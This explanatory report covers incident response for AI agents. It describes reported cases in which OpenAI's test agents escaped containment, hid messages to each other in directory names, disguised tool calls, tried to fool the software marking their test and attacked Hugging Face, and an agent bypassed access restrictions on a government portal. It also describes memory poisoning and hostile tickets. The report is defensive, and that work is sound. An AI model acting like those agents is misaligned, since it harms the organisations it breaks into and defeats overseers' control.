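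| **Poisoned input** | A ticket containing instructions to open other customers' records | Harbor can't carry out the instructions | Remove the ticket and any memory of it, and restrict what a ticket can make Harbor do |
| **Uninstructed departure** | Tool calls that no ticket or other input asked for | Harbor can't continue its mistaken plan | Correct the task, context or permissions |

Killing Harbor's process would deal with only two of these causes, because it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the credential. A responder who doesn't yet know the cause should therefore begin with the credential.

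The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre varies its first steps according to what responders can see, so they can act before the investigation is finished. If an agent is misusing tools, they disable the tools or make them read-only. If a program is running unsafe text from the model, they turn off the feature that runs it. If a plugin looks compromised, they disable it.

Kovrr, which sells software for measuring cyber risk, says that deciding what kind of incident has occurred takes longer than stopping it. Often there is no attacker to remove, and responders fix the problem by deciding what the agent should be permitted to do. SC Media says an agent can also depart from its task without an attacker if a conversation grows too long and the harness cuts off the part containing a safety rule, which replacing Harbor's key wouldn't restore.

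Ferncliff could also give Harbor a short-lived token that works only for the customer who opened the ticket. This would greatly limit the damage from a thief, a hostile ticket or a model error. Harbor's current key works for every customer. Company policy requires such keys to expire after 90 days, but nobody put this one on the replacement list.

### When responders fix the wrong cause

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the incidents in which OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's agents reached real systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary meant to contain them, while Anthropic's and Google's agents had internet access that their testers hadn't intended. Calling all of these incidents "rogue AI" hides that difference. A stronger sandbox would help in OpenAI's case, but preventing the other incidents requires someone to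 check the sandbox's internet connection before each run.

OpenAI's responders also dealt with a break-in before the attack on Hugging Face. In late June, the company's agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, and eventually caused an outage. Responders removed the compromised deployment and revoked credentials, and the tests resumed. But agents in separate runs had been using Artifactory to leave each other messages, and after the rebuild they resumed by hiding them in directory names. In July they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Raftari concludes that responders should fix the path that led to the incident as well as the last exploit they saw.

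The search for other victims can also miss some. Anthropic's first review of its test runs missed an incident from January because it left out some sessions, and Anthropic found the incident only when it examined them. A responder who reports that no other customer was affected should say which records she searched and which were missing.

Raftari worked from public accounts, many written by the companies involved, and relied on press reports for the Google case. The paper's proposed system for preventing such incidents is untested, but the paper's advice to responders doesn't depend on it.

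### What a replay can show

An investigator who finds a suspicious ticket will want to give it to Harbor again and see what happens, but the result may differ from the original. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, which is called sampling. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how a provider's computers do the arithmetic can change the text. The customer records may also have changed since the incident, and the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model.

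A few normal replays don't show that the ticket is harmless. Suppose it makes Harbor misbehave one time in five. The chance that ten replays all look normal is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. The investigator would need 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the ticket causes the fault only one time in a hundred, she would need 299.

Old decisions are harder to replay. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that helped decide loan applications. Two years after a newer model replaced it, a lawyer asks why the agent rejected a client's application. To answer, the lender needs the model, prompt, data, tools and policy from the day of the decision. A snapshot from the day the agent retired may not be enough, because any of these may have changed after the decision.

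Replays are still useful, and there are two ways to run them. In a playback, the investigator feeds the model's recorded outputs and the recorded tool results through the harness instead of calling the model. The harness should then make the same requests as before. This can reveal a fault in the harness, such as a missing permission check. A playback requires the model's exact words, and CoSAI advises keeping the raw output because the model may not produce it again.

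In a fresh run, she gives the model the same input and lets it respond again. She should use a copy of Harbor with imitation tools and no working credentials, or the replay could cause another incident. If Harbor opens other customers' records in 9 of 50 runs with the ticket and in none of 50 without it, the ticket can cause the fault. She still needs the run record to determine whether it did so on the morning of the incident, because a thief might have been using the key at the time.

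### Cleaning the memory and undoing the damage

An attacker who can't access an agent's memory can still poison it. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user asks harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to store false reasoning. The agent retrieves that reasoning when someone else asks about the same subject. In one case, attackers planted false reasoning about a patient's treatment, and a medical agent used it to answer later questions about that patient. A tester who asked about any other patient would have seen nothing wrong.

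Tech Jacks Solutions recommends cleaning the memory by finding out when it was poisoned, restoring a snapshot from before then, and rechecking the decisions the agent has made since. Restoring the snapshot also deletes the useful notes the agent stored after it was taken. Responders could remove only the poisoned entries, but the agent may have copied the false reasoning into summaries or passed it to other agents. If they can't trace those copies, the older snapshot is safer. If no snapshot is clean, they should start with an empty memory.

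For the rest of the agent, responders should also build a new machine from a version they trust and issue new credentials. Copying the old machine could bring back a scheduled job or a key that the agent had saved.

Rebuilding Harbor won't repair the hotels' records. As Zava (2026) writes in *AI Agent Write Safety*, "Redeploying yesterday's code does not undo today's writes." Ferncliff keeps all its customers' data in one database, so restoring last night's backup would also erase every booking made since. Ferncliff needs a list of Harbor's changes with the earlier values, so that staff can reverse them one at a time. If a hotel has since corrected a booking by hand, automatically reversing Harbor's edit could undo the correction.

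Other systems may have acted on the false records or may depend on the agent's work. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record for a weekly renewal system. Once the agent is off, the system sends quotes based on old information. Somebody has to take over the updates until the agent returns.

### Checks before a restart

Before returning Harbor to service, Ferncliff should test whether its new controls would have stopped the incident. It can start by replaying the recorded requests. If Harbor's new token covers only the customer who opened the ticket, the API should reject every edit to another customer's records. This test gives the same result each time because it doesn't depend on the model's output. The team should also check that the rejection triggers an alert and that Harbor can still correct a guest's name.

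Changes to the model's instructions are harder to check. Microsoft warns that responders may not be able to verify a change in a model's behaviour as quickly as they can verify an ordinary software patch. If Harbor resists a hostile ticket in all 100 fresh runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ferncliff should have the API refuse the request when it can, rather than rely on a new sentence in the prompt.

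CoSAI calls for trying to reproduce the attack, wider testing by people acting as attackers, and a phased return with closer monitoring. Harbor could spend its first week drafting replies without changing any records, then make changes with a person's approval, and go back to working alone only if those go well. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises companies to set clear criteria for any restart. Ferncliff should write its criteria down before the tests begin, so that nobody relaxes them because support tickets are piling up.

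## Who can identify an agent that comes from another organisation?

Ferncliff's responders can pause Harbor and read its conversation because Ferncliff runs it. If another company's agent had edited the bookings, the responders would have only the requests that reached Ferncliff's systems to work from.

A victim can usually tell from those requests what the agent did, when, with which credentials and from which network addresses. But an address often leads only to a cloud company with thousands of customers, or to a computer that the agent has taken over. The operator, whoever runs the agent, has the agent's instructions and run record. The model provider has the text of each call to the model and knows which account made it. However, neither the operator nor the provider can match a stranger's complaint to one of its sessions without something to search for.

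Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) accept in *Who Owns This Agent?* that investigators can connect the two sides in a single case by combining logs, payment trails and legal requests. They doubt this can keep up as agents multiply, because every case needs a separate investigation across several organisations.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

The best documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents they were. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Together they give this timeline:

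| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **11–13 July** | Agents broke into its production systems | It didn't know that its agents were responsible |
| **16 July** | It had contained the attack, and announced that an autonomous agent system was behind it but that it didn't know which model | It had not connected the attack with its test |
| **17 July** | It heard from OpenAI, one of its customers | It asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
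| **19 July** | It still didn't know who was responsible | An alert led it to suspicious activity by agents in its own research systems, and it began stopping the tests |
| **20 July** | It recognised evidence that OpenAI had found | It linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent | It announced publicly that its models were responsible |

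On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, whether OpenAI had also been affected. OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried out the attack four days after Hugging Face's announcement and nine days after the break-in began.

The connection depended partly on luck. Later activity inside OpenAI's network triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to start investigating.

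On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. From these matches, the companies could tell they were probably investigating the same incident.

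As Chocron and colleagues say, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible, but the server name was a useful clue. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name, so it isn't clear whether the companies could have connected the attack to OpenAI sooner.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the same type of cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Judging in hindsight, OpenAI says that a system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

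### Two reconstructions of the attack

Hugging Face first analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial AI models refused to help because the log contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

Its later technical report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Responders reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs, which they recovered from an outside computer while fighting the intrusion, and compared them with Hugging Face's own logs. Most victims won't be able to recover an attacker's logs, so they should expect a much less complete record of the attack.

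OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning, and invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine them. Over six days, the researchers worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see many actions but couldn't so easily count the agents behind them.

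The two sides also reached different conclusions about motive, which a victim's logs can leave uncertain even when they support a good account of what happened. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the test's solutions. After reading the transcripts, the METR and Redwood researchers thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the software that marked the test worked so they could fool it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

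The researchers also found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The researchers had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted API credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the timeline for 16–21 July still depends on the two companies' accounts.

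### Longer gaps in Australia and at Anthropic

Services Australia learned only after 84 days that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public government files. Goli says the agent was researching government spending on medicines when it encountered access restrictions on a government portal and bypassed them.

The 84-day figure comes from dates in Goli's opinion article rather than a statement by OpenAI or the agency, so it needs more caution than the Hugging Face timeline. Goli also doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the access, so it's unclear whether OpenAI noticed late and needed better monitoring, or noticed early and should have told the agency sooner.

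In Anthropic's cases, the operator found the victims by searching its own records. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

Anthropic says it had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the partner that provided the tests, Claude did have access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Even a victim that had traced the activity to the test might not have known whether to contact Anthropic or the partner.

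Anthropic later widened its search and found a fourth incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the same partner had built the tests in all four cases, and Anthropic notified everyone affected. The January incident that Anthropic's first review had missed didn't become public until September, at least seven months later. The evidence was in Anthropic's records all that time, but nobody had searched that part of them.

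### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Chocron and colleagues propose a way for a victim to give model providers something to search for. Their system hides a marker, which they call a canary, in material that the agent will read. When the agent sends that material to its model, the provider's log records the marker next to the customer's account.

Suppose an unknown agent keeps messaging Ferncliff's support desk, posing as different guests to get their booking details. Ferncliff reports it to an authority that the providers recognise, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority then traces the agent as follows:

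1. It places a marker where the agent will read it. For example, the support desk's next reply might include the reference code RMA-7T4Q19.
2. It notes when the agent received the reply and asks each participating provider to search a short period around that time.
3. Each provider searches the text that its customers' agents sent to its models during that period. The authority never sees unrelated conversations.
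4. If a provider finds a match, it identifies the session and the account. It can warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation.

This works best when the authority can send the agent a message. Otherwise, it has to predict which pages or systems the agent will visit and leave markers there. If it guesses wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing.

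A victim may be able to use the method even after the agent has stopped. Chocron and colleagues allow any text that the agent read to serve as a marker, if it is long enough and unique within the search period. If Ferncliff's server had sent the agent an error message containing a unique number, a provider could search for that number later. Ferncliff would need a copy of the message, and the provider would need to have kept its log.

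The researchers assume that the provider is honest, keeps logs linked to accounts, and doesn't tell the operator about the search. They expect no help from the operator, who may rewrite or discard anything before it reaches the model. An operator can easily defeat a reference code by having another program paraphrase every message first.

Against such operators, the researchers use ordinary features of the content's meaning or style, such as a caller's angry tone, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a web page. Many innocent sessions contain one of these features, so the authority secretly chooses several, and a session matches if the provider's software detects enough of them. The operator may know every feature the authority could choose, but not which ones it chose. Removing every candidate feature should make the agent worse at its job, because these features are part of the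 information it works with.

### How well the markers worked

The researchers tested the method on 200,000 chats they generated with a language model, web pages from a public archive, and a hacking agent given 15 puzzles built for the study.

When nothing filtered the agent's input, a simple search found every reference code planted in chats and hacking puzzles. Codes in web pages were less reliable because software often removes parts of a page before an agent reads it. When a language model extracted the content first, each visible code for which the researchers plotted results still survived more than 60% of the time.

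The table shows the results for features of meaning and style. In each test, the authority chose five.

| Material | Features needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web pages** | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| **Chats** | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
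| **Hacking puzzles** | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any it found. This hid about four in five of the marked chats. It had little effect on web pages, probably because a page repeats its subject in headings, menus and text.

The last column matters most for anyone who might be falsely accused. If there were 10,000 unrelated chats during the search period, about 150 would match by chance, so the provider would have only a list of suspects. The authority could repeat the process with new features and look for a session that matched both times. Only about two of the 150 would match again if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a long conversation may contain many of the features.

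A stricter rule reduces false matches but misses more agents. When the authority chose nine features and required six of them, the search wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked chats and missed 21% of marked ones.

An operator who knows that rule could discard every chat containing six or more of the possible features. This would hide the agent from the search, but the operator would also lose 84% of ordinary chats. That loss would make a customer-service agent useless, though a fraudster who can start thousands of chats cheaply might accept it.

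Rewriting also damages the messages. In another test with nine features, it more than doubled their length and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers, while the search still found 84.7% of the marked chats. The researchers measured this damage at a different setting from the one in the table, so it doesn't show what the operator would lose by hiding four chats in five.

These laboratory results are promising, but the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. The researchers also didn't try the method on a commercial provider's live logs.

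### Operators that the method can't reach

An operator who runs a model on its own computers leaves no log with a provider. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that most capable agents use hosted models because they are stronger and easier to set up. Even the malicious group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used a hosted model. But if providers began tracing agents routinely, malicious operators would have a good reason to run their own models. Hugging Face analysed the attack on its systems with a model it ran itself, so self-hosted models can already do demanding security work.

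A provider may also identify the wrong person. If a thief runs an agent with a stolen API key, such as one from the OpenCode leak, the provider's log leads to the key's owner. A marker on a public page can cause a similar mistake, because unrelated agents may read the page too. The authority could reduce this risk by giving every visitor a different code, but the agent it is tracing could still pass its code to someone else's agent.

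For these reasons, a match should be treated only as a reason to investigate. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, record each request, and have staff review any match before acting on it. An urgent threat might justify pausing a session for an hour while someone checks the match. Closing an account or naming its owner to the police should require further evidence.

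It is uncertain whether markers would have helped Hugging Face. The agents belonged to an internal OpenAI test, so the search would have worked only if OpenAI had included its own research systems as well as its customers' accounts. Any agreement between providers should cover both.

### Should agents sign their requests?

Alternatively, every agent could identify itself to each site it visits. HTTP Message Signatures, an existing web standard, could provide the basic mechanism. The operator would publish a public key on its website and keep the matching private key secret. A gateway would sign each of the agent's requests with the private key. The signature would cover the destination and the time so that nobody could reuse it elsewhere. The site would check the signature against the public key and record the operator's name.

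If Services Australia had received signed requests, it could have looked up the operator as soon as it noticed the access, without having to ask every model provider to search its own logs. Signatures also work when the operator runs its own model, and they let a site block one operator's agents without blocking everyone who uses the same cloud company. In return for signing, an agent might get access to sites that turn away unidentified software.

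**Privacy.** An agent's request may mention an illness or a legal problem, and the site that receives it doesn't need to know whose agent it is. If each person's agent had its own permanent key, sites could compare their records and follow that person around the web. Chocron and colleagues say one advantage of their method is that ordinary operators don't have to register in advance or constantly reveal who they are. A signature could name only the company running the service, not the customer, and include a new random number for each run. If the company received a justified complaint, it could use the number to find the customer.

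A malicious operator can leave out the signature. Sites could refuse all unsigned requests from agents, but they would first have to distinguish agents from people. Even a cooperative operator can lose control of an agent that moves to another computer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through an outside machine, so a gateway on OpenAI's network would not have signed requests from that machine.

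A valid signature has the same limits as an agent's name in a log, since someone may have stolen the key or an outsider may have injected the instruction. An unsigned request is even weaker grounds for suspicion, because most ordinary software doesn't sign its requests. A false accusation could have serious consequences. Schneier suggests that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, it would have caused an international crisis.

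Signatures are probably most useful for agents whose operators mean well, which includes many agents that go wrong by accident. With a signature, a victim would know whom to contact. Markers are better suited to unsigned agents, if those agents use a hosted model.

### Contacts, logs and notice

Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in touch on 17 July, so a lack of contact details didn't cause the delay. OpenAI had asked about its own data, and Hugging Face's public statement contained no server or account names that OpenAI could have searched for. If Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server name by then, it could have sent it to OpenAI privately and perhaps had an answer the same day.

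Every operator and model provider should publish a security contact that someone answers at weekends, since the attack on Hugging Face took place largely over one. A victim's first message should include:

- the times of several distinctive actions, in UTC
- network addresses, server names and accounts that the agent used
- unique text that the agent sent or received
- fingerprints of any stolen keys, but not the keys themselves
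- a request to stop the activity and preserve the records

The operator can use the fingerprints to check whether its agent held a stolen key, so the victim doesn't have to send a working secret. Sharing a fingerprint is safe for a long random key but not for a short password, because someone could guess passwords until one produced the same fingerprint.

The recipient should search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions, preserve any matching records before stopping the agent, and reply even if it finds nothing. A victim who knows that three large providers have searched and found nothing can concentrate on other possibilities.

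These cases also suggest roughly how long to keep logs. A company that deleted its records after 30 days could have investigated the Hugging Face attack but not the Australian access. Even six months would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident if the company found it only shortly before September. A year would be a safer minimum for the list of actions, the credentials used and the fingerprints of what the agent read. A company could delete the full text sooner to protect privacy, but a provider could then search only for markers whose fingerprints it had stored separately.

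Victims need to keep their own logs, which Parnes values most as evidence, for just as long. Otherwise, when the operator contacts them, they may have nothing to check its account against.

A duty to notify victims would help when an operator already knows what its agent did. The operator could have to notify them within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect an intrusion, even if it hasn't yet worked out the cause. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, so this rule would have made no difference in that case. It might have made a large difference in Australia, depending on when OpenAI noticed the access.

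The first notice could be short and open to correction. It should state which systems the agent reached and when, what the operator has stopped, and which records the operator has kept. The operator should send it to the victim as well as any regulator, because the victim may need to cancel credentials at once. If the victim has already gone to the police, the notice can also name a contact. Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

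OpenAI now plans to specify in advance who decides whether to notify affected outsiders and which kinds of agent behaviour its staff must report to more senior colleagues. It is also building a system to end tests automatically if on-call staff don't respond to an alert. These changes could help victims hear sooner, but they are still the operator's promises about its own conduct.

METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents, including which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. When an incident involves two organisations, an early investigation should also compare their logs and establish when each learned what had happened. The METR and Redwood researchers couldn't do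 this in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their work.
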